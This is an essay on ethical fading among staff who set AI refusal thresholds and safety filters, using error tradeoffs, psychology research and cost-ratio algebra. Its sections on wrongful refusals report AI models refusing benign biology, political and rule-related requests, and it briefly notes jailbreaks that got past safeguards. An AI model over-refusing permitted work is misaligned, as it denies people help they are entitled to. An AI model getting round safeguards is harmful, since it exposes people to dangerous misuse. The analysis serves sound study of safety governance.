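# Ethical fading among staff who tune AI safety filters and refusal thresholds

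## What the people who tune refusals decide

Companies that build AI chatbots employ people to decide which requests the chatbots will refuse. These people decide where to set a cut-off score, how to word a policy and which training examples to use. The decisions look technical, but they also affect who gets help and who comes to harm. This work could plausibly be subject to ethical fading, a concept from the psychology of business ethics in which a target, a deadline or some other feature of a decision hides its ethical side from the person deciding.

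A refusal is a response in which a model declines all or part of a request. Harmful and harmless requests often look alike. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, opens with a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same question may come from someone planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building a bomb. No rule sorts such requests perfectly, so somebody has to choose the point at which the system declines, called the refusal threshold. The threshold staff are the engineers, policy writers, analysts and product managers who set or approve it.

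A safety filter can make two kinds of error: wrongful refusals, where the system turns away a harmless request (false positives), and missed harms, where it answers a harmful one (false negatives). Moving a given filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better filter can reduce both, so a fall in wrongful refusals is not enough to determine whether missed harms rose or fell.

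### Where the threshold sits

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 account of the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers around it, and detection of misuse after the fact. Threshold staff make choices in each of these layers and in a couple of other places.

The safety filter is the most easily adjusted of these. It is a separate classifier that scores a request or an answer and can block it when the score passes a chosen cut-off. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage filter. A probe that uses very little compute screens all traffic by reading the main model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to fire on some requests "that we know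 are likely benign", because a filter that blocks only clear cases will miss more of the dangerous ones. The company calls this band of probably harmless, blocked requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

A cut-off means little until someone has written down what the filter should detect. Anthropic's biology filter learns from a written set of rules that the company calls the classifier's constitution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff changed that filter in August. They rewrote the rules to add detailed exemptions for benign uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, built new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. Drafting the rules is the sensitive step. People who draft such rules disagree about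 ordinary cases. Yang and Crosier Samuel, two Harvard students who wrote up a guest lecture by Ziad Reslan of OpenAI's product policy team, report that their class split almost evenly on whether Facebook should leave up a post quoting Joseph Goebbels, which its defenders read as a warning about propaganda. The class then tried to write rules for generated images, including whether a Renaissance-style beheading should count as prohibited violence, and ended up with policies full of loopholes. Reslan told them that drawing the line anywhere creates edge cases.

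Refusal training moves the threshold inside the model. Developers train a model on example requests and reward the answers they prefer until it learns to decline some requests itself. The threshold then depends on which examples the staff include and how they grade them, rather than on a number they set. OpenAI has since shifted from teaching the model a yes-or-no verdict on the request to what it calls safe completions, which train the model to make its answer safe and allow it to give partial or general help. The threshold can also differ between users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model so that staff can make its refusals more conservative for users flagged as high-risk, and it applies stricter thresholds in some areas to users it believes are under 18.

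Trained refusals and filters can hide each other's failures. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, examined several versions of a later OpenAI model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the outer filters off, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the problem. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

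Staff also set the pass mark in a release test. xAI, the developer of Grok, adopted a numerical one in 2025. As quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the company would accept a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The critique calls such thresholds "near-meaningless", arguing that meeting them is little evidence of safety. Much depends on which queries the test includes. In its framework of June 2026, xAI (2026) makes evaluations a precondition for public release but adds that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment" of all the evidence, which gives the people deciding more discretion. Similar standards can stop a release. OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in the words quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it "didn't quite meet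 the bar".

Deployers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model through a developer's interface, or API, make the last set of choices. When a filter blocks a request to Fable in Anthropic's own apps, the request usually goes to a less capable model by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that API customers have to opt into this arrangement and configure it; otherwise the request stops. Deployers also write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it found that the safety instructions in its own app's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. A deployer who leaves those instructions out therefore gets a somewhat looser product without choosing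 to. The effect may be modest. In a small test that Yang and Crosier Samuel describe, their classmate Hugh Van Deventer varied the system prompt on two versions of one small open model, and the prompts changed refusals much less than the safety training did.

### Who does the work and what they watch

Policy specialists write the rules, and researchers and engineers build the filters. Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. Contract workers help train moderation systems, and their jobs often expose them to disturbing material, according to the review of earlier research in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for frontier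 capabilities, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. These details may change, since OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's procedure is for large decisions, and companies seem to publish much less about who approves an ordinary adjustment to a filter.

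Officially, the staff track both harmful responses and refusals of legitimate requests. OpenAI's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of test conversations in which the model's response breaks no safety policy, and the company plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. For GPT-6 Astra it reported a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one axis with no loss on the other, but warned that it had built the safety tests from difficult cases, so the error rates do not describe average traffic. Anthropic also reports both a harmless response rate and an over-refusal rate, including when the results are unflattering. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1, a sibling of Fable 5.1, rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had.

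Once a model is in use, staff probably hear more about the harmless requests it refused than about the dangerous ones it answered. People complain when their harmless requests are refused, and Anthropic invites these complaints because they help it narrow the safeguards. People who got the dangerous answer they wanted have no reason to report it. Companies therefore have to look for missed harms, by paying testers to attack the model or, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, by opening a channel where security researchers can submit jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards).

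Wrongful refusals are also a commercial constraint. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic filter was hard to deploy because it refused 0.38% of live traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Its replacement refuses 0.05% and, according to the same paper, also resists attacks better.

### One change, two headlines

In this invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its staff are choosing between two settings of the same filter.

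| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 950 (95%) | 900 (90%) |
| Missed harms | 50 | 100 |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 1% | 0.3% |
| Wrongful refusals | 9,990 | 2,997 |
| All errors | 10,040 | 3,097 |

Suppose the staff move the filter from setting A to setting B. They can truthfully report that wrongful refusals fell by 70%, that missed harms doubled, or that the filter's overall accuracy rose from 99.0% to 99.7%. The accuracy figure sounds like pure progress because harmful requests are so rare here that any measure combining the two errors almost entirely reflects wrongful refusals.

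Under B, 6,993 more people get the help they asked for each day, and 50 more harmful requests succeed. B is an easy choice if those 50 are requests for insulting limericks, but very few people would choose it if they are requests for help in growing a pathogen. The choice depends on how many wrongful refusals should count as much as one missed harm, which is the threshold's implied cost ratio. That is a question about values, and the figures in the table can't settle it.

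Real announcements can also give a figure for one error and not the other. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its revised biology filter had cut biology-related fallbacks, the cases in which a blocked request goes to a weaker model, by about 85%. It gave no figure for missed harms, saying only that it had verified that the filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. This does not show that missed harms went up. The company had started from a filter so broad that it blocked almost all biology questions, and it retrained the classifier instead of just moving a cut-off, so the filter may have lost very little of its ability to catch harmful requests. But readers cannot work out from the 85% figure whether missed harms changed.

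Companies sometimes tighten thresholds too. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding work. Anthropic enlarged the cybersecurity safety margin again for the next version, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that model's safety documentation.

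### Wrongful refusals hurt people too

Wrongful refusals are an ethical matter, just as missed harms are. A nurse who cannot get a dosage question answered loses something, as does a dissident who cannot get a leaflet written. Treating wrongful refusals as only a customer service problem would bias the inquiry, because every loosening of a filter would then look like a moral lapse.

The measured rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and trickier set. On another hard set of harmless prompts, outside filters blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so the filters caused nearly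 three quarters of the wrongful refusals. The rate also depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5 mini's was 32.8% when software searched for stock refusal phrases but 20.9% when the whole response was judged, because the model often apologises and then answers anyway.

The harm from refusing too much is clearest in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on research prompts of differing risk. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Those figures are rough because they come from 12 prompts with five attempts at each. Still, Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of prompts across all risk levels, so it barely distinguished the harmless questions from the rest. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost nothing at any risk level, which is also worrying.

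Some refusals are arguably wrong for moral reasons rather than factual ones. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reasons that undermined the rule, but this did not stop them from declining. Pattison and Manuali call this a failure of moral reasoning. A developer might answer that a model cannot check whether a user's story about an unjust rule is true. That justifies some caution, but not obviously this much.

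The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from five companies to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 14% of these requests for countries with permissive speech laws and 34% for countries with restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the King of Thailand and cited the country's lèse-majesté laws, although the Board sent its requests from an Australian internet address. The Board used few prompts and could not establish the cause, which might be biased training data, deliberate restriction or both. If the cause was training data, the models shielded autocrats from criticism without anyone at these companies choosing that outcome.

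Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a change in refusals over time was deliberate or accidental. Dai and colleagues built a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1, as OpenAI had said it would. But GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel-related text rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Neither change was announced. Somebody may have weighed those changes carefully, or they may have been side effects of updates that nobody thought would affect those topics.

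### The argument about fading

Setting a refusal threshold means weighing the people whose harmless requests would be refused against the people who would be hurt by harmful requests that succeed, so it is a moral decision whether or not anyone in the meeting describes it that way. The worry about ethical fading is that staff stop noticing this because in their daily work they see only a false positive rate, a chart or a launch date. They may then loosen a safeguard and sincerely call it calibration. Each small loosening becomes the baseline for the next, until the company reaches a threshold it would never have approved in one step. If the fault lies more in how companies arrange the work than in the character of the people doing it, rearranging the work should help, for instance by changing who approves a threshold, what they must write down and whom they answer to.

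It is easy to show that these choices have moral content, but much less certain that the work hides it from the staff, and some of the public record suggests that it doesn't. When Anthropic explained why it had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, it wrote that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic" and that it knew legitimate users would be frustrated. Whoever wrote that was considering both the danger of misuse and the frustration to users, at least when writing for the public. No published experiment seems to have tested what the same people attend to when they revise a filter for the fourth time in a busy month. For now the evidence has to come from laboratory studies of other people making other decisions, from industries with longer histories of loosening their own safety limits, and from the few episodes that AI companies have made public.

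## What ethical fading is, and what it is not

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) introduced the term in *Ethical Fading* to explain why they thought more ethics training would not have prevented scandals like Enron's. They suspected that many executives never see the moral side of a decision, whereas ethics courses assume that executives see it and need encouragement to act on it. In their definition, the "moral colors of an ethical decision fade into bleached hues", meaning that someone treats the decision as another kind, usually a business decision, and judges it by the standards for that kind.

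They trace this to self-deception. Something in the surroundings prompts a person to self-deceive, which makes them less likely to treat the decision as an ethical one, and they then do something they would otherwise condemn. A later definition, in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019), describes a cognitive process in which other pressing issues, tied to the goal at hand, mask the ethical ones. By this definition, a goal that takes up all of a person's attention is enough to cause ethical fading, even without self-deception.

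### What helps the ethics fade

Tenbrunsel and Messick name four enablers of self-deception: euphemism, the slippery slope, errors about causation and the limits of one's own point of view. They wrote about business in general, so the examples from threshold work below are invented.

Euphemism is the most familiar route to ethical fading. Accountants call a practice "aggressive", companies "right-size" their workforce, and the tobacco industry, faced with research showing that its product was addictive, fought to redefine addiction. Tenbrunsel and Messick accept that people need metaphors to simplify the world, but they worry about metaphors that hide the moral side of a decision, and especially about descriptions that turn into explanations. Suppose a filter team starts calling blocked requests "friction". The shorthand is harmless as long as everyone remembers that some of those blocks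 stop people who want to poison someone. Six months later, somebody proposes a looser cut-off because it "reduces friction", and nobody asks for any other reason. A team can also redefine the harm, as the tobacco industry tried to do. If policy writers narrow the definition of a prohibited weapons request, the measured number of missed harms falls, even though the model answers the same questions as before.

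The slippery slope combines two processes. First, repetition numbs people, so they reproach themselves less each time. An analyst who reads hundreds of flagged conversations about poisons every week might well stop flinching by the third month. The second process, which Tenbrunsel and Messick call induction, happens when each step is too small to look different in kind from the one before, so a series of innocent-looking steps can end somewhere unacceptable. The analyst's colleagues might raise a cut-off from 0.50 to 0.70 in steps of 0.02, comparing each proposal only with the last one.

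Mistakes about what caused a harm let people place responsibility elsewhere. People tend to blame an individual and overlook the system around them. They also assign blame in ways that suit themselves, and judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts. After a bad incident, a filter team could blame the user who wrote the jailbreak or the reviewer who approved the latest change, and overlook the refusal target that had pushed every recent change in the same direction. Leniency toward omissions may matter most for filter teams, because a missed harm is something a filter failed to stop. Where a product has several layers of safeguards, each team can also assume that another layer will catch what its own misses.

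Finally, people can see a situation only from their own position. An engineer whose debugging questions keep setting off the filter knows how a wrongful refusal feels, but has probably never met anyone hurt by an answer the model gave. A biosecurity specialist may struggle to picture the graduate student whose experiment has stalled because the model refused to help. Tenbrunsel and Messick go further and treat any belief in one's own objectivity as self-deception. This seems too strong, because the concept then can't distinguish a team that has lost sight of the harm from one that has thought about it carefully and reached a view.

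### Bounded ethicality

Ethical fading belongs to a larger family of failures that Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji (2005) called bounded ethicality. In *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, they extended bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for the limits on how well people reason, to decisions with ethical content. They argued that people depart from their own values without noticing, and in a predictable direction, because they unconsciously protect a view of themselves as moral, competent and deserving.

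People who see themselves as moral, competent and deserving see no conflict of interest to examine, because they believe they would resist temptation, would judge correctly anyway, and have earned whatever they gain. In one set of studies that Chugh and colleagues review, about 85% of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer. In another, participants who learned about self-serving bias lowered their expectations of other people's objectivity but not of their own. Professionals are not obviously better. In 2000 Joseph Berardino of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen assured the US Securities and Exchange Commission that auditors' professionalism took care of the independence problem, but two years later the firm had collapsed over its work for Enron.

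People keep flattering beliefs about themselves most easily when nothing contradicts them. Chugh and colleagues describe research in which people overrated their general concern for the environment but gave more realistic answers about things like recycling, which somebody could check. Staff who set refusal thresholds rarely hear about missed harms, so they could overrate their own caution for a long time. Those who took the job because they care about safety may be more prone to this than most, since they have good reason to think of themselves as careful. This is an inference from studies of other people, and nobody seems to have tested it on a safety team.

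Ethical fading is only one route to bounded ethicality. Chugh and colleagues give the case of an employer who is committed to treating applicants equally but unconsciously prefers one race or gender. Such an employer might think hard about fairness throughout the interview and still favor the wrong candidate, which would not be fading because the employer was thinking about the ethics the whole time.

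### Before, during and after the decision

Ethical fading is thought to come and go over the course of a decision. Tenbrunsel and three co-authors proposed a model in 2010, since applied to negotiation by Rees and colleagues, that divides a decision into three phases. During prediction, people imagine how they will behave, and they think about their principles and who they would like to be. These concerns are called the "should self". During action, practical concerns and self-interest, called the "want self", take over, and the question becomes "What makes sense for me at this moment?" During recollection, people think about their principles again and remember having behaved better than they did.

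In *Always the hero to ourselves*, Moore (2016) illustrates the last phase with a story from her own life. She once sublet her room in New York for a summer and kept the tenant's deposit, which she remembered as an agreed payment for wear and tear. Years later her old roommate told her off for it, and Moore realized she had invented the agreement.

A threshold team could go through the same cycle. In January its members write that they would never trade safety for a launch date. In launch week they are thinking about a refusal rate two points above target and a meeting at four. At the June review they remember weighing the tradeoffs carefully. If so, the principles people profess at planning meetings and reviews are poor evidence of what they were thinking about in launch week.

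The model fits this work less neatly than it fits negotiation. A negotiator who lies about a used car profits from the lie, so what he wants conflicts with what he should do. A salaried engineer gains little directly from a lower refusal rate. She may want to finish the job or please her manager, but she may also want to help a nurse who can't get a dosage question answered, which is a legitimate "should". The danger in her case is that one moral concern crowds out another, and the model does little to explain that.

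### Four explanations that look similar

Moral disengagement is the easiest of these to confuse with fading. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, starts from the idea that people normally hold back from wrongdoing because they would condemn themselves for it. They can switch off this self-condemnation by giving the act a worthy purpose, a softer name or a flattering comparison. They can also pass responsibility upward or spread it around a group, play down the damage, or blame and dehumanize the victims. A disengaged engineer might think that a competitor's model already answers these questions, that the policy team signed off, and that the information is all on the internet.

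She has seen the problem and has an excuse for it. In a pure example from Moore, an MBA student wrote in an essay that theft was wrong and that he would never steal, then mentioned that he took a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. When Moore pointed out the contradiction, the student replied that it wasn't theft, because the company was greedy and the cost to it was trivial. He knew exactly what he was doing but didn't count it as the kind of act he disapproved of.

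Euphemism appears in both theories, so a soft word alone doesn't show which one applies. Someone may use it as an excuse after seeing the harm, or may learn it on the first day of the job and never notice the harm. Bandura also draws attention to sentences with no agent, which make an act look like the work of nameless forces. Engineers routinely write such sentences, for example "The threshold was adjusted," without a guilty conscience.

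Normalization of deviance, a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in studying the Challenger disaster, occurs when an organization comes to accept a departure from its safety norms because nothing has yet gone wrong. Suppose a company's limit for missed harms is 5%, and it launches a filter at 6% under a temporary exception. After three months without an incident, the company adopts 6% as the limit. Everyone involved knows the figures and reports them honestly. The process requires no self-deception, and an auditor would look for it in the sequence of approved limits rather than in what employees were thinking.

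With motivated reasoning, a person does ask whether a change is safe, but handles the evidence unevenly because they want a particular answer. Moore recounts a study in which people dipped a test strip in saliva and waited for it to change color. They waited 60% longer when they believed a change meant good health than when they believed it meant disease. She also describes how Hewlett-Packard executives kept asking the legal department whether investigators could impersonate board members to get their phone records, until they heard that it was not technically illegal. A filter team would be doing the same if it reran a disappointing evaluation and stopped at the first good result.

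Vague evidence makes this easier. In another experiment that Moore describes, participants had to sell a used car of uncertain mileage. Some learned that it had done between 74,000 and 76,000 miles, and others that it had done between 60,000 and 90,000. Sellers with the wider range were much more likely to tell buyers it had done 60,000 miles. Estimates of missed harms often have wide error bars, and a team that wants to launch can quote the low end.

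In an open trade-off, the staff know that a change will help some people and expose others to harm, and they decide that it is worth it. This is not ethical fading, because they see the ethical stakes. Outsiders may think the decision terrible, but they are then disagreeing with the staff's values or estimates.

### The same change made four ways

Suppose an engineer raises a filter's cut-off from setting A to setting B in the earlier example, accepting 50 more missed harms a day in exchange for far fewer wrongful refusals. Here are four versions of this engineer.

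| | What she notices | What she believes | What she writes in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical fading | Wrongful refusals are above target | This is ordinary tuning | "Recalibrated cut-off" |
| Moral disengagement | More harmful requests will get answers | People can find the answers elsewhere, so it hardly counts | "Recalibrated cut-off" |
| Motivated reasoning | Missed harms might rise, so she runs tests until one looks fine | Missed harms have not risen | "Recalibrated cut-off" |
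| Open trade-off | Both kinds of error will change | The help is worth the extra harm | "Loosened cut-off; expect about 50 more missed harms a day" |

The filter behaves identically in every version, and three of the log entries match word for word. All three are relabeling, because the change is a relaxation. What differs is what she has in mind about the 50 requests. The engineer who reasons her way to a convenient answer has a false belief about them. The disengaged engineer has a true belief and an excuse. The engineer whose ethics have faded has no belief about them, because the question never came up. (There is also a fifth engineer, who knows that the change is a relaxation and writes "recalibrated" to avoid a review. She is lying, and nobody needs a psychological theory to explain her.)

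The categories are reasonably distinct in theory, but people will drift between them. An engineer who told herself in March that the information was available elsewhere may make the same change in September without thinking about it, so the labels apply to decisions rather than to people. The table omits normalization of deviance because one engineer can't do it alone. Any of these four engineers could be taking the sixth step in a series that the organization has stopped questioning.

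Whether the change was right is a separate question that depends on what the filter blocks. An engineer who weighed everything openly may still have made an awful decision, while the one who never thought about the 50 requests may have made a sensible one by luck. Fading is a problem because that second engineer would have made the same change to a filter that guards against pathogens.

### Can people hide something from themselves?

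A liar has to know the truth to lie to somebody else. If self-deception works the same way, an engineer must know that her change will let harmful requests through before she can hide this from herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, this traditional picture leads to two paradoxes. The static paradox concerns how anyone can hold contradictory beliefs at once. The dynamic paradox concerns how anyone can succeed in fooling themselves with a plan they know about.

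This is a difficulty for the 2004 version of ethical fading. If the engineer knows about the extra missed harms, their moral side has not completely faded. If she doesn't know, she has merely overlooked something, which is not self-deception. Tenbrunsel and Messick acknowledge the paradox and leave open whether self-deception is a conscious act or an unconscious process. Bounded ethicality avoids the difficulty because it requires no hidden knowledge. But both theories then predict the same raised cut-off, even though they give quite different accounts of the engineer's mind.

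Psychologists have tried to show that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. In a 1979 experiment that Moore describes, Gur and Sackeim played participants thirty recordings of voices, asked them to say which were their own, and measured the electrical response of their skin, which is stronger when people hear themselves. The response to their own voices was the same whether or not they recognized them. Gur and Sackeim concluded that participants had recognized their voices unconsciously even when their answers were wrong. But a bodily reaction to a familiar voice is very different from secretly knowing that a decision is wrong. Moore adds that most research on self-deception does not show people holding two contradictory beliefs.

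One reply is to reject the comparison with lying. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that self-deception looks so puzzling only because people model it on one person deceiving another, which is intentional and requires the deceiver to disbelieve what the victim believes. On his account, a person can form a convenient false belief by handling the evidence in a biased way, without ever having held the true belief. This avoids the puzzle but makes self-deception very similar to motivated reasoning, and it still doesn't explain the engineer who never asked the question.

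Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, offers a different solution. He accepts that nobody can believe what they know to be false, and reserves the term "self-deception" for acting in ways that keep oneself uninformed. A person can do this while only suspecting the truth. His 1999 article gives an example from the Iran-Contra affair, in which the US secretary of state told a presidential adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know." A product manager who asks for the wrongful refusal figure every week but has never asked how many harmful requests get through might be doing the same.

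Bandura's version also better explains a case that Rees and colleagues offer as ethical fading. A trader recalled that colleagues had recommended Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund despite knowing that its steady returns were statistically impossible. "You'd stop yourself from wondering," the trader said. The trader had noticed enough to be suspicious and chose not to find out more, whereas ethical fading means not seeing the issue.

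The remaining option is to drop self-deception and treat fading as a failure of attention, as the 2019 definition allows. This is probably the most defensible version for threshold work, but it gives less reason to hold people responsible. On the traditional picture, self-deceivers fooled themselves on purpose, which helps explain why people blame them. An engineer who was simply busy looks negligent at worst, and if her manager gave her one number to watch, much of the negligence may be the manager's. The remedies may also differ, since a reminder might be enough for someone who overlooked the missed harms, while someone who is avoiding the subject will probably find a way around the reminder.

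### What would count as evidence

Much of the existing research can't distinguish between these explanations. In one negotiation experiment, participants who could win $100 misrepresented their position more than those who could win $1. The obvious explanation is that they calculated that lying was worth it. Rees and colleagues suggest that the larger prize may instead have focused participants on themselves until the ethics faded. They reinterpret findings on nine features of negotiation this way, including power, competition and anonymity, but acknowledge that the role of fading still needs to be confirmed. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but the findings are consistent with both explanations.

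It is easier to show that someone noticed an ethical problem than that she didn't. If an engineer's first message about a change says "this will let more bad stuff through" and she then logs it as "recalibrated", she noticed the problem. Skipping an available test for missed harms is weaker evidence of awareness, because she may suspect what it would show or may be short of time. The evidence would be stronger if she ran the test only when she expected good results.

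Proving that somebody was unaware is much harder, and asking them afterwards does not help much. Moore describes an experiment in which participants were told that people with healthy hearts could keep an arm in very cold water for an unusually long time or, in another version, an unusually short time. When they then tried it, 71% shifted their endurance in the healthy direction, and most participants denied having tried to. They may have been sincere or embarrassed. An engineer who claims never to have thought about missed harms is just as hard to assess, and also has a job at stake. Chugh and colleagues favor indirect measures such as reaction times, which do not rely on people's reports. These can show how closely someone associates two ideas, but not what she was considering when she approved a change.

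It would be better to ask an open question at the time, such as "What did you weigh up?" The engineer can then answer without mentioning the harm, whereas "Did you consider the harm?" would put it in her mind. Even with an open question, people leave out things they think are too obvious to mention.

Her reaction when someone points out the harm could also help. Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage (2012) call a temporary inability to see the ethical side of a decision "ethical blindness", which people recognize only later. Someone in that state ought to be surprised when a colleague mentions the 50 requests, while a disengaged person ought to have an answer ready. A change of behavior after a reminder is harder to interpret. In a study by Bersoff that Moore cites, overpaid participants were less likely to keep the money if someone asked them directly whether the amount was correct. The question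 may have brought the ethics to mind or made keeping the money feel more like lying.

The most promising test would begin before the decision, because bounded ethicality means departing from one's own values, and a researcher has to know what those values are. In January, the company could ask its engineer how many wrongful refusals she would accept to prevent one missed harm. Moving from A to B makes sense only if her answer is below about 140, because the change spares 6,993 people a wrongful refusal but adds 50 missed harms. Suppose she answers 1,000 and then approves the change in March. She may have changed her mind for good reasons, but then she should be able to give them. If she is startled by the two numbers and puts the cut-off back, it is fairly likely that she had not been thinking about missed harms at all.

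## When a threshold change is a recalibration and when it is a relaxation

Three of the four engineers in the earlier example wrote "Recalibrated cut-off" in the log, and all three entries were wrong. The same entry would have been accurate for a different change. A reviewer can check whether it is accurate with a definition of calibration and a little algebra, without knowing what the engineer was thinking.

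### Two meanings of "calibration"

A filter is calibrated in the statistical sense if its scores match the real frequency of harm, so that, for example, 20% of the requests it scores at 0.2 are harmful. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used to test nine filters in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They grouped each filter's verdicts by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were right, and averaged the gaps. Once people have agreed on what counts as harmful, whether a filter is calibrated in this sense is a question of fact.

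In everyday speech, calibrating something means adjusting it. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, to mean resetting a cut-off so that a classifier hits a chosen error rate. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), which is about software that decides when to offer a user a hint, advises developers to "recalibrate the threshold" whenever they change the underlying model, because the cut-off that gives 2% false alarms varies more than threefold across six models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, uses "calibration thresholds" more loosely, for the balance each model strikes between helping people and suppressing harmful content.

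Resetting a cut-off to hit a target error rate is often innocent. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested simple filters that read a model's internal activity. They set the filters to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the filter still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. Resetting the cut-off on stored harmless prompts generally restored the intended rate. "Recalibration" is a fair name for that, because it reversed an increase that nobody had chosen.

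But the same procedure works just as well if the team picks a new target of 0.3%, in which case "recalibration" describes a decision to answer more harmful requests. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends recalibrating after any change to a model, but adds that a separate evaluation is needed to tell whether the resulting setting is useful. In its main example, a stricter limit on false positives cut them from 4% to 0.8%, but also reduced the share of target cases the classifier caught by 6.3 percentage points. Measurement cannot determine whether that tradeoff was a good one.

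When a team announces "we recalibrated the filter", its colleagues will assume that the old setting was inaccurate. They will trust the new one more, as people trust a recalibrated thermometer, without asking whether it is fair. If the team announced "we now think a missed harm is half as bad as we used to", somebody would probably ask who made that judgment.

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists must make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Richard Rudner claimed they must, because the evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, retold in Kaivanto and Steel's *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (2019), people should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists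 need not accept hypotheses at all. In his view, they should report the probability that a polio vaccine is safe, then let the doctor treating a child and the vet treating a monkey weigh the consequences.

Jeffrey's division of labor suits safety filters fairly well. Engineers can estimate the probability of harm, and whoever answers for the consequences can choose the cut-off. In everyday use, "calibration" covers both jobs, so someone with authority only to estimate the probability can end up choosing the cut-off without anyone objecting. The two jobs are also not entirely separate. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that developers already make social value judgments when they build a classifier, because they have to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error in training.

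### The cost ratio behind a cut-off

Suppose a calibrated filter gives a request a probability *p* of being harmful. Let *R* be the cost of a wrongful refusal and *H* the cost of a missed harm. Blocking the request is a mistake if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × *R*. Allowing it is a mistake if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is *p* × *H*. The filter should block when blocking costs no more than allowing:

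(1 − *p*) × *R* ≤ *p* × *H*

Rearranging this gives the threshold, *t*:

block when *p* ≥ *t*, where *t* = *R* / (*R* + *H*)

The same equation works backwards. Given a threshold, the implied cost ratio is:

*H* / *R* = (1 − *t*) / *t*

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for classifiers in general and noted that acting on the less likely possibility can be rational. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a filter with a threshold of 0.05 blocks a request that is 90% likely to be harmless, which is the right decision if a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

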